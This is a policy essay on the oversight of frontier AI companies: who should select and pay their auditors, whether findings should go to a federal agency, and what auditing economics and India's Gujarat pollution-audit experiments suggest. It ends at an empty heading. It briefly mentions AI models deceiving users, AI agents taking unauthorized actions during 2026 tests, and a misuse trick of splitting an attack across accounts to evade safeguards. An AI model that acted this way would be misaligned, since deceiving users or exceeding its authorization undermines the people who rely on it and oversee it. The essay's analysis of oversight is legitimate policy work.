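# Who should appoint the auditors of frontier AI companies, and should they report to a federal agency?

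## What a frontier AI audit is and what is in dispute

A frontier AI audit is an outside examination of a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The auditor checks the company's systems, practices or public claims against a stated standard and reports a judgment. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a system as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best available on a broad set of capability tests, so the list of frontier companies changes as the technology does. It currently includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

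The case for such audits is that much of what an outsider would need to know about a frontier model is confidential, often for good reason. A detailed account of a model's safeguards, for example, would also help someone trying to defeat them. An auditor sees the confidential material and tells everyone else how far they can rely on the company's claims, much as accountants do for corporate finances. Brundage and colleagues hold that frontier AI auditing, in their full sense of the term, does not exist yet. For now, a small field of outside testers works on terms that the AI companies largely set. The dispute is therefore about who should choose the auditors, who should pay them, and whether their findings should go to a US federal agency.

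### One promise, three examinations

Suppose a company publishes a safety framework, its own rules for measuring and limiting severe risks. In it, the company promises that before releasing any new model, it will test the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the model scores above a set line, the company will hold it back until safeguards are in place. Outsiders could examine that promise in three ways.

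An evaluation measures what a model can do. For example, an evaluator might give the model a set of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. The result does not show whether the company will act on it. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside work with non-public access to frontier models has been of this type, and a growing share of it also measures what models tend to do, such as whether they deceive their users.

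A compliance audit checks whether the company kept its promise. The auditor needs records more than hacking skill: the test and release dates, proof that the version tested was the version released, the score, and the name of whoever approved the launch. A company that promised to test a model before launch but tested it two days afterward would fail the audit, even if the test was excellent.

An adequacy assessment asks whether the promise was good enough in the first place. Are the tasks hard enough to show what a determined attacker could get out of the model? Is the line in a sensible place? Does a test before release come too late, if the company's own staff have been using the model for months? Would the safeguards stop someone who breaks an attack into harmless-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts? (Academics have demonstrated that last trick, and it has since turned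 up in real misuse.)

The difference matters because companies write their own frameworks. A compliance audit alone rewards modest promises because they are easier to keep. Brundage and colleagues criticize many frameworks for setting the bar for unacceptable risk very high and describing safeguards vaguely, which leaves a compliance auditor with few specific claims to check. An adequacy assessor has plenty to check but no agreed standard to apply. The assessment therefore relies more on the assessor's judgment, so it matters more who the assessor is and whom they want to avoid displeasing.

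Terminology varies between documents. Brundage and colleagues extend "evaluation" to organizations as well as models, while the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill, reserves "assessment" for the review of adequacy.

Audits also differ in how much the auditor takes on trust, so a finding that nothing is wrong can mean very different things. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Near the bottom, the auditor of the cyberattack promise would rely heavily on test results the company provided. At the top, the auditor could rule out serious deception, including the possibility that the company had hidden another dangerous model. They think the two highest levels are not feasible yet. They recommend the lowest level, which they equate with the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI, and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for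 the leading companies.

### Five choices inside "independence"

Nearly everyone who wants audits wants independent ones. The word bundles together at least five decisions:

1. Who selects the auditor? A company that selects its own can shop for a lenient one and drop a strict one. The alternative is an assigned auditor, whom a regulator, a lottery or some other neutral body picks.
2. Who pays? Usually the company under audit, if anyone does; philanthropy covers much of the rest today. Insurers could pay instead, or a levy on the industry, or a fund that a regulator runs.
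3. Who sets the standard? It may be the company's own framework, an industry code or a statute. There is also a second standard, for how the auditor must work, and a different body may write that one.
4. Who receives the findings, in what form and how soon? The answer is the reporting line. A full report might go to the company's board, an edited one to the public, and either or neither to a government agency.
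5. Who can punish a bad auditor? An agency that issues licenses can revoke them, and a court can impose fines. Without either, only the auditor's reputation is at stake.

Who selects the auditor, who pays and who receives the report are separate questions. If a company pays an auditor whom a regulator selects, the auditor gains nothing by pleasing the company, because the company does not decide who gets the job next year. If the government pays but the company selects, the auditor still has a reason to please the company, which can choose someone else next time. And if the regulator both selects and pays but the report goes only to the company's board, a strict auditor could discover that nobody ran the cyberattack test, and only the auditor and the company would know.

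A single safeguard rarely secures an auditor's independence. AEF-1, the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluators, forbids payment that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues endorse the rule but call it insufficient, because an auditor may still believe that future work depends on a favorable report. Even an evaluator that takes no fee needs the company's permission to examine its next model, and a company that disliked the last report can refuse.

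Stricter independence rules are hard to apply because qualified people are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred full-time staff worldwide specialize in testing frontier AI for safety, and many of the field's experts own shares in the companies they would examine. As a compromise, they propose barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit, while letting other team members take part if they disclose their holdings. Specialist firms could also find it hard to meet the independence rules used in other fields, which often treat a client as a threat once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm whose only clients were five frontier companies paying equal fees would get 20% from each.

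People also disagree about how much of the auditing the government should do itself. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors under public supervision. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts and to match the industry's pace, and that a government that did all the auditing would concentrate too much power over AI in one institution. They are equally firm that private auditing without public oversight would end up being done only for show. They are less definite about who should receive the results. They say boards and executives should see full reports, and regulators should see them "in some cases." Much of what legislators now have to decide is which cases those should be.

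### From a 2020 proposal to a vetoed bill

Miles Brundage and colleagues argued for third-party auditing in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). By then more than 80 AI organizations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to check whether the organizations followed them. The group described four possible arrangements without choosing among them: an independent body with government-backed powers to police and sanction, auditing wholly inside government, auditing by private expert organizations, and internal audits whose results the company partly discloses. They doubted that licensing auditors was feasible in such a varied field, and noted that the audited companies, the industry's largest firms or taxpayers would have to pay for audits. They recommended a task force to study how to conduct and fund them.

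Six years later, the funding question was still open. Brundage and colleagues (2026) don't recommend any payment model because they consider the evidence thin, and they call for research that makes progress on the question by the end of 2026.

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) added a practical argument for outside auditors. Rival developers who show each other their secrets risk breaking antitrust law, and an auditor who inspects each developer separately avoids several antitrust problems. The paper, too, left open the mix of public and private auditors and who would fund them.

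The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, took up the idea. It asked for public comment in April 2023, received more than 1,400 replies, and published its *AI Accountability Policy Report* in March 2024. The report describes accountability as a chain in which companies release information, independent evaluators and auditors use it, and their findings lead to consequences such as liability or regulation. NTIA recommended that federal agencies require independent audits and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI, and that the government work with others on guidelines for audits and auditors.

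The agency's model was financial auditing. Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024) reported that the agency's head, Alan Davidson, drew the parallel when he presented the findings. Financial auditing uses the firm-pays model, in which the audited company both selects the auditor and pays the fee. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients.

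Some critics opposed the whole approach. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation argued in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) that American businesses should spend their money on AI engineers instead of auditors and lawyers, and that voluntary frameworks adapt faster than regulation. The point about speed has some force, since a fixed checklist for AI would become outdated. But outsiders would still need a way to find out whether a company followed its voluntary framework, which is the job of a compliance audit.

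California's legislature went further in August 2024, when it passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The bill applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A State Assembly committee had proposed that audits begin in 2028, but the final text moved the date up to January 2026. The bill's audit clause shows how differently one law can settle the five questions.

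| Choice | Answer in SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The developer, every year |
| Who pays | No rule; presumably the developer, as the party hiring |
| Who sets the standard | For the developer, the statute. For the auditor, a state agency, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models |
| Who receives the findings | The public and the state Attorney General receive an edited copy from the developer; the Attorney General can demand the full text |
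| Who can punish the auditor | The Attorney General, by civil suit |

The state would have written the rules for auditors, but each company would have hired its own auditor, and the board would have had no say in the choice. Board members could not have held a financial interest in any company the board regulated.

Developers also faced larger penalties than auditors. An auditor could be fined up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a ceiling of $10 million for a related series. A developer whose violation caused harm, or an imminent threat to public safety, could be fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train its model. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fine would be $10 million, about 200 times the auditor's maximum for a first violation. No clause expressly allowed an official to bar an auditor from future work, a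 penalty that might have worried an audit firm more than a fine.

SB 1047 also blurred the line between compliance and adequacy. Its audit was formally a compliance audit, but one of the duties the auditor had to check was the duty to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of catastrophe. An auditor could hardly certify that without judging whether the company's safety protocol was any good. If the protocol had included the cyberattack promise, confirming that the company ran the test would not have been enough.

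Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The Office of the Governor's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) begins by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and costliest models could create a "false sense of security," as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. The Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill* (2024) quoted his objection that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Both objections concern which models the law should cover, not who should appoint an auditor, so the veto left the dispute over appointment largely unchanged.

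### The summer of 2026

The question became urgent in the summer of 2026, when AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, took unauthorized actions during tests. The company in the running example could keep its promise to test before release, and pass a compliance audit on it, even if the test put outsiders in danger. An adequacy assessor would also have to ask how securely the company contains a model during the test.

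The answers under consideration in October 2026 are the FRONTIER Act, with its licensed independent verification organizations; the American AI Security Act and other proposals for the government to evaluate models itself; the voluntary White House Accord; the embedded evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit; state audit laws; and proposals for a neutral body that would assign auditors to companies.

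## How choosing and paying an auditor can bias the result

Economists studied the firm-pays model in financial auditing long before anyone proposed audits of AI companies. They start with an auditor who has found a serious problem. The auditor can report it and risk losing the client, or sign a clean report, meaning one that finds nothing wrong, and hope nobody notices. A purely self-interested auditor tells the truth only if

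*p* × *L* > *B*

where *p* is the chance that someone exposes the false report, *L* is what the auditor then loses (fines, lawsuits, other clients), and *B* is the business that honesty costs. Plenty of auditors would tell the truth at a loss, of course. The inequality shows how much a system relies on their doing so.

### A worked example

All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose an auditor expects $20 million in future profit if it keeps an AI company as a client. The company has a 90% chance of keeping the auditor after a clean report and a 30% chance after an adverse one. An honest adverse report would therefore lower the chance of keeping the client by 60 percentage points and reduce the auditor's expected profit by $12 million. If being caught issuing a false clean report would cost the auditor $50 million, honesty is more profitable only when the chance of being caught is above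 24%.

Now suppose the actual chance is 10%. The expected loss from a false clean report is $5 million, so the auditor can expect to net $7 million by signing it. The table changes the terms of the example, mostly one at a time.

| Case | Cost of honesty | Loss if exposed | Chance of exposure | Expected loss from a false report | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $12m | $50m | 10% | $5m | No |
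| A neutral body assigns the auditor | $0 | $50m | 10% | $5m | Yes |
| Back-checks | $12m | $50m | 30% | $15m | Yes |
| Shortage of auditors | $12m | $10m | 10% | $1m | No |
| Shortage, with assignment | $0 | $10m | 10% | $1m | Yes |

Having a neutral body assign the auditor removes the $12 million incentive to please the company, but only if that body ignores the company's complaints and the auditor isn't hoping to sell the company something else.

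In a back-check, a second party repeats part of an audit. This raises the actual chance of exposure above the threshold, which stays at 24%.

The shortage matters because a regulator's heaviest threat is usually to revoke an auditor's license, a sanction the FRONTIER Act also relies on. If the law requires every frontier company to have an audit and only a handful of firms can perform one, revoking a license leaves some companies without an auditor. Financial auditing has a version of this problem. *Competition in the Audit Market* (Gerakos and Syverson, 2013) describes a market with legally required demand and few suppliers, in which policymakers have worried about losing one of the four largest firms. Auditors can predict that a regulator will hesitate to revoke a license, so they discount the threat. Once the loss from exposure falls to $10 million, honesty costs an auditor more, at $12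 million, even if exposure is certain. More back-checks can't change that, but assigning auditors to companies still helps.

The inequality leaves out the auditor's effort. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defined the quality of an audit as the probability, as the market judges it, that the auditor will both discover a breach and report it. An assigned auditor with a guaranteed fee has little reason to hide a problem, but also little reason to spend an extra month looking for one. Back-checks also encourage effort, since a second examination can catch carelessness as well as dishonesty. A field trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, combined assignment with back-checks and changed who paid.

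### Why a client is worth so much

The $20 million in the example may seem odd, since competition among auditors might be expected to reduce the profit from each client to zero.

*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) restates DeAngelo's argument. The first audit of a company is expensive because the auditor has to learn how the company works, and later audits cost less. Bidders who foresee those savings compete away the profit from them by offering the first audit below cost. An auditor might bid $3 million for a first audit that costs $5 million, expecting to earn back the $2 million, plus a normal return, from later fees. Until then, the client has a hold over the auditor, because the auditor can recover its loss only if the client keeps hiring it.

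Under the same theory, an auditor with many clients has more to lose by bending a finding for one of them, because doing so risks the profit from all the others. DeAngelo compared that profit to a bond the auditor posts as security for honest work. Suppose again that honesty costs $12 million, and that exposure would drive away every other client, each worth $20 million. Honesty then pays only if the chance of exposure is above 60% for an auditor with one other client, or above 15% for an auditor with four.

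Simunic and Stein wrote that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing, and they found the link between an auditor's size and its chance of discovering a problem very vague. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, add that research on firm size has been inconclusive. They also point out that losing a client may badly damage a partner's career even if the firm survives the loss, because a partner's career depends on a few accounts. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had an internal group responsible for holding its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leadership overruled that group's recommendations on Enron.

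A learning curve is more plausible for frontier AI, because an auditor has to understand a company's training systems, records and security arrangements before it can test much. The theory's reassuring part, that having many clients keeps an auditor honest, applies less well because there are too few frontier companies for a specialist auditor to have many clients.

### Bias that the auditor does not notice

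An auditor may also bias the result without realizing it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue that most compromised professionals never decide to deceive anyone, but that pressures build up gradually and slant their conclusions while they still believe they are objective. The researchers call this process "moral seduction."

The bias arises partly because people who want to reach a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more harshly. The paper cites research that found the same tendency in professionals. The bias also comes from the auditor's task, which is mostly to approve or reject what the client has written. People are more willing to approve someone else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves. An adequacy assessor who begins with the company's own safety framework is in the same position. Assessors might be less biased if they wrote down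 their own view of the risk before reading the company's.

Small concessions also accumulate. The company that promised to run a cyberattack test before each release might run it a day late in the first year, and the auditor accepts the explanation. In the second year the test is a week late, and the auditor lets it pass because objecting would mean explaining why a day was fine. In the third year the company skips the test for a model that it describes as a minor update. Moore and colleagues describe a similar sequence in accounting, which ends in the fourth year with the auditor and client working together on a cover-up. They suggest making companies change audit firms on a fixed schedule. This would be difficult in frontier AI because each new auditor would have to learn the company from scratch, and there are few auditors to rotate among.

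If this account is right, penalties deter less than the inequality implies. An auditor who does not think they are lying will not compare the fine with the fee. Even one who knows the report is false may misjudge the comparison, because the loss of a client comes soon and exposure comes late, if at all. Moore and colleagues cite evidence that people who must choose between a sure loss and a gamble on a worse one tend to take the gamble. In the table, back-checks made the false report $3 million more expensive than the truth, which may be too little to change what auditors do.

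Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, ran experiments in which people gave public statements and private judgments about a matter in which someone else had a stake. Affiliation with the interested party swayed even the private judgments, despite clear incentives to be objective, which suggests that participants believed what they were saying. For real audits, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues concede that only indirect evidence connects a client's power to hire and fire its auditor with worse audits. Another scholar, Nelson, argued for trusting the auditing profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk.

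Unconscious bias also limits what assigning auditors can achieve. An assigned auditor has no hope of reappointment by the client, but one who spends months among a company's engineers, likes them and might want to work there is still affiliated with them. Disclosing the conflict may not help. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) describes earlier research in which disclosure made bias worse, because advisers felt it had given them permission to act in their own interest. This is a problem for Brundage and colleagues' compromise on shareholdings, which relies partly on disclosure.

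### Shopping for a lenient auditor

A company that can choose among several auditors may get a favorable report without influencing any of them. Suppose that a safety framework is inadequate, and that each auditor, working honestly and independently, has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. If the company hires two auditors and publishes only the more favorable report, the chance that the framework passes rises to 36%. With five auditors, it rises to 67%.

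*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) combines shopping and dishonesty in one mathematical model of credit rating agencies. These agencies grade the risk that an investment will default, and are paid by the issuer, the firm selling the investment. In the model, an agency sets its fee, studies the investment and shows the issuer its proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Issuers won't pay to publish a bad rating, so an agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one.

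An agency with bad news will therefore inflate its rating whenever the fee is larger than the expected damage to its reputation. To find that damage, multiply the chance that the agency's bad news is correct by the chance that a bad investment defaults, and then by the value of the agency's future business. If those are 80%, 50% and $10 million, the expected damage is $4 million, and any fee above that buys an inflated rating. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

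Some investors understand the rating agency's incentives and discount its ratings, while others take ratings at face value. The more trusting investors there are, the higher the fee an issuer will pay for a good rating. Bolton and colleagues conclude that ratings inflation is worst in boom times, when trust is high and defaults are rare.

They also found that, under a broad range of assumptions, the market works better with one rating agency than with two. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer a second chance at a good rating. The result depends on the setting. In their earlier model of banks that recommend their own products, competition reduced overselling. Licensing more AI auditors would therefore not necessarily make audits more reliable if companies could still choose among them and withhold the reports they disliked.

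New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main rating agencies under which issuers would pay upfront, whatever the rating. In the model, this removes the incentive to inflate ratings but doesn't stop shopping, because issuers can still request ratings from several agencies and choose among them. To stop that, a regulator would also have to make issuers disclose every rating they had requested. Even then, an issuer that could guess which agency was strict would not ask it for a rating. An agency that is paid regardless also has less reason to do careful work, so someone may need to oversee its methods.

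Like the Cuomo plan, AEF-1 does not allow payment to depend on the result, but it still lets a company sound out several auditors before choosing one. A reader who sees a favorable audit cannot tell how many auditors the company approached first. Assigning each company an auditor would address this, because the company would get only one auditor and one report.

### The case for reputation and competition

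There is also a serious argument that a company choosing its own auditor may look for the one its audience trusts most. The company buys an audit to convince outsiders of something, and they are unlikely to believe a report from an auditor known for leniency.

Simunic and Stein summarize the economic argument that when investors can't tell honest managers from dishonest ones, honest managers have a reason to pay extra for a strict audit, because dishonest managers would not dare to buy one. This would explain why companies often moved from a local accounting firm to a well-known national one when they first sold shares to the public. Evidence that investors noticed the difference was weak at the time. One study of 51 listed companies that switched between large and small audit firms from 1973 to 1979 found that share prices moved in the expected directions, but the differences were not statistically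 significant.

For reputation to work, someone has to find out when an auditor was wrong. In the credit model, a default reveals the error. Severe AI risks offer no such regular test, because a company can have poor safeguards for years without a disaster. If weak safeguards had a 2% chance each year of causing a visible catastrophe, the chance of exposure over five years would be about 10%, compared with 24% in the worked example. Exposure would also come too late for the people harmed. So reputation probably can't discipline AI auditors unless back-checks, whistleblowers or incident investigations also expose their mistakes.

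In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments set the outcomes they want from AI regulation and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve them. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works at Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one, and could switch. An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), distinguishes this from self-regulation on the grounds that the government, not the regulated company, decides what regulation must achieve.

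For example, to address the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon, the government would announce a date by which every developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. An expert group would then judge license applicants against a general principle, roughly that their testing should justify high confidence that attackers cannot get meaningful help from the model. As the science improved, the group would make the principle more specific. Testing companies would compete to meet it at the lowest cost.

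Hadfield and Clark argue against having a government agency run the tests. They think that good methods for testing AI have to develop as fast as AI does, and that only a market will attract enough money and talent. Like Brundage and colleagues, they doubt that governments can hire the right experts, and they add that any who joined would lack the incentives and support to invent new tools. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield asks why Congress should not simply fund CAISI, the federal government's AI testing center, and answers that the necessary tests "don't exist yet." She helped develop the licensing model, so she is not a neutral judge of it, but her point about missing tests is hard to dispute.

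Under the proposal, though, the company still chooses and pays its regulator, so the $12 million is still at stake. Hadfield and Clark recognize that private regulators might help their clients cheat. They rely on the government to check results and to suspend or revoke licenses, and they expect competing regulators to expose each other's cheating. Companies would choose on price and efficiency alone, since every licensed regulator would already have met the government's quality standard.

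That last step depends on whether the government can measure quality. It can count accidents for self-driving cars, but for biological weapons there will hopefully be no incidents to count, so the expert group would have to judge the quality of the tests instead. This takes much of the expertise that Hadfield and Clark say governments lack. Judging a test is easier than inventing one, but officials who can't do either will license applicants based on how convincing they sound.

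The small number of frontier AI companies is a further difficulty. Hadfield and Clark suggest that overseeing five or ten private regulators would be easier than overseeing 1,000 AI companies. But there may be fewer frontier companies than regulators, and licensing would then add to the government's work. Hadfield and Clark admit that a market with only two or three developers could hardly support competing regulators. The model therefore looks better suited to AI in hiring or banking than to frontier companies.

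Hadfield and Clark also describe two failures of this kind of delegation, both under weak government oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies were protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. Before the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight was badly underfunded, as government inspectors had repeatedly warned. They say their model cannot make up for a lack of political will.

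### Would a government appointer do better?

An auditor appointed by an agency has a reason to please that agency. This is harmless if the agency wants the truth. But if officials would welcome a particular finding, an auditor who hopes to be reappointed has an incentive to report it, just as an auditor hired by a company has an incentive to report what the company wants.

Officials may want the finding that the industry wants. Hadfield and Clark say regulatory capture usually happens through campaign money, lobbying, professional networks that officials share with the industry, and reliance on information that companies supply. Their own proposal faces the same pressures because it depends on a licensing agency. A captured body that appoints auditors could do more damage than a captured licensing agency, because it alone would choose every company's auditor.

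Elected politicians can also pressure an agency to weaken its rules. In June 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, drafted strict rules on auditor independence, including a ban on selling certain other services to audit clients. According to Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, the large accounting firms lobbied against the draft and sharply increased their political donations. Members of Congress then pressed the SEC and its chairman, Arthur Levitt, to weaken it. The SEC compromised and let auditors keep selling consulting services as long as their clients disclosed the fees. Moore and colleagues see this as part of a cycle in which an industry wins favorable rules, goes too far, suffers a public backlash after a scandal, and recovers its influence once the anger fades. An agency with power over AI auditors would probably go through the same cycle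 and be strongest just after an incident and weakest after several quiet years, when auditors also fear exposure least.

Pressure on an auditor can also work against the company. According to Hadfield, the federal government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off access to Fable 5, its most capable public model, within days of its launch, citing national security. Anthropic disputed that the technique at issue was dangerous and objected that it had seen almost none of the evidence. If the government had also chosen the auditor in that dispute, Anthropic and everyone else could reasonably have doubted a finding against the company.

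Choosing the auditor by lottery from a qualified pool would remove most of this problem, because neither the company nor an official could reward a convenient report with more work. Someone would still have to decide who belongs in the pool, and a captured or partisan agency would apply pressure through that decision. But admitting auditors under published criteria is more visible than choosing one for a particular company, and it takes less technical knowledge than running the tests.

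Sending the findings to an agency creates another problem, because companies are likely to share less with an auditor who reports to someone with the power to punish them. Engineers who would have talked freely may answer only written questions that a lawyer has reviewed. An example with invented figures, based on DeAngelo's definition, shows how much this could matter. Suppose an auditor with open access discovers 80% of serious problems but reports only half of them because the client chose and pays it. The public or the board then hears of 40% of the problems. An assigned auditor who reports to an agency might pass on 95% of what it finds but discover only 40% of the problems because the company has become guarded. The agency would then hear of 38%, slightly less than the public or the board did, even though the auditor reports far more of what it finds.

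The real effect could be smaller, or could go the other way. Companies can already withhold information from auditors they choose themselves, and employees worried about safety may speak more freely if someone with authority will read the report. The effect also depends on the reporting rules. A law could send the agency only serious findings, or give the company a few weeks to fix a problem before the agency hears of it, although a delay is dangerous when the model is already in use. It could also give auditors a legal right to records and staff, and penalize companies that withhold them. That right would help auditors obtain documents more than it would help them learn what employees think, because no law can make an engineer volunteer a concern that nobody has asked about.

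## Experiments that changed who chose and paid the auditor

The main experimental evidence on these questions comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court set up India's first system of third-party pollution audits. Every plant with a high potential to pollute had to hire an outside firm to measure its air and water pollution three times a year. The firm sent an annual report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which could fine a plant, cut off its water and electricity, or close it.

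By 2009 the auditors, the plants and the board all agreed that the reports were unreliable, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network whose economists studied the system. The board asked the researchers to help fix the system. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year field experiment that followed.

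### The Gujarat audit experiment

The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, to a new audit system. The other 240 stayed in the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who selected the auditor | The plant | A lottery |
| Who paid | The plant | A common pool |
| Fee per audit | Negotiated; about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees |
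| Back-checks | None | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, chosen at random |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Extra pay in the second year |
| Who received the report | The state regulator | The state regulator |

For the back-checks, technical staff from the colleges repeated the auditor's measurements soon afterward, using the same technology and procedures. Auditors under the new system knew this might happen but not when. The researchers also had measurements repeated at plants in the old system to find out how accurate those audits were.

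Audit reports in the old system were very inaccurate. Suppose the legal limit is 150 units and a chimney emits 200. An auditor who wants to keep the client reports 145, which passes but still looks plausible. If many auditors do this, their readings cluster just below the limit. For particulate matter (soot and dust), auditors placed nearly three-quarters of plants in a narrow band just under the standard, while the back-checks found only 19% there. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the particulate standard, but the true figure was 59%. Overall, 29% of the audit reports falsely showed pollution below the relevant limit.

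Many of these auditors probably skipped some of the tests. A full audit cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so an auditor who did every test for the average fee would have lost money.

Under the new system, the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as compliant fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 6%. Readings still bunched slightly below the limit, so some auditors may have continued misreporting some results.

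Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more accurately at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This is encouraging for frontier AI, which has few qualified auditors, because it suggests that the same people can produce much better audits on different terms.

The plants also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. J-PAL attributes this pattern to the board saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. An honest report could cause a plant emitting several times the limit to lose its electricity, but a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear.

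### An agency received the false reports too

Under both systems, auditors reported their findings to a government agency with the power to punish, yet the reports under the old system were still false. A law that sent AI audits to a federal agency but let each company keep choosing and paying its auditor would have the same structure as Gujarat's old system, and the agency might receive many falsely reassuring reports.

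The board did punish plants, and almost 10% of them had lost their water or power for some period in the year before the experiment. But it had apparently made little use of the audits. In a teaching case on the program, Harvard Kennedy School (2016) recounts that manufacturers called the audits useless because the board had never done anything with the reports. In 2010 the Gujarat High Court ruled against the manufacturers, kept the program, and ordered the board to act on the reports, so that the data would not "collect dust in the archives of the office." The ruling covered the whole audit program, so it shouldn't distort the comparison between the two groups of plants. But it may have made all of them take an honest report more seriously, so the same reform might reduce pollution less where nobody expects the regulator to respond.

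All the auditors in the experiment had the same reporting line, so it can't show whether companies become guarded when an auditor reports to an agency. Pollution auditors also depend less on a company's candor than AI auditors do. If they have access to a plant's chimney and drain, they can measure its pollution whether or not the manager trusts them.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The trial simultaneously changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them, how much they were paid and how their work was checked, then added pay for accuracy a year later. It shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed. In terms of the incentive inequality, assignment reduces what an auditor loses by reporting honestly, and back-checks raise the chance that a false report is exposed. Either might have been enough alone.

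The larger fee usually gets too little attention. The new system paid auditors nearly twice the old average and, unlike the old system, covered the cost of a full audit. Perhaps some auditors had invented readings mainly because the old fees were too low to cover real ones. If so, plants might have received much better audits from auditors they chose themselves, as long as the law set a high enough minimum fee. Assigning auditors without raising the fee might also have produced independent auditors who still skipped the measurements.

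Separating these effects would take a trial with more groups of plants. For example, one group could be assigned auditors at the old fee, and another could choose its own auditors but face back-checks. No such trial appears to exist, nor does a published replication of the Gujarat experiment in another industry or country.

Gujarat adopted most of the package. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie, 2019), which supported the study, reports that in 2012 the board's leaders approved random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic experts, and that they put these into practice in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the experiment with prompting the reform. The adoption shows that a regulator wanted the new rules and could run them, but it isn't a second test of whether they work. The two-year trial also gave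 plants little time to find new ways of influencing auditors they had not chosen.

J-PAL considers it reasonable to assume that suitably adapted reforms would produce similar results in other third-party audit markets. I expect many readers to agree in the case of restaurant hygiene or factory safety. For frontier AI, whether the assumption holds depends on how much of an audit resembles taking a measurement.

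### Extra inspections did much less

The same four economists tested whether more government inspections would increase compliance at plants in Gujarat. The inspectors work for the regulator and are separate from the private auditors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of inspection at one group of plants and required the regulator to choose the extra inspections at random. The plants increased their compliance only slightly.

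The researchers think the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they concentrated on those they expected to be dirtiest. Those plants might receive ten visits a year, while half of all plants received less than one. Random visits found fewer extreme violators. Using a mathematical model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that the regulator's targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

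The threefold figure comes from simulations in which the regulator tries to reduce pollution as much as possible. A captured regulator would use the same discretion to avoid inspecting the firms it favors. Even in Gujarat, the researchers found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. More truthful audits could help inspectors decide where to go.

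A frontier AI regulator could still assign auditors by lottery and let them look wherever trouble seemed likely. The audit experiment used chance to decide who examined a plant, whereas the inspection experiment used it to decide which plants received extra visits. Suppose a company runs 20 versions of its models, and one of them, available only to staff, has weak safeguards. An auditor who checks one version at random has a 5% chance of picking that one, and checking two raises the chance to only 10%. An auditor who has read the incident log may go straight to the version with weak safeguards.

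### Investors as the appointing party

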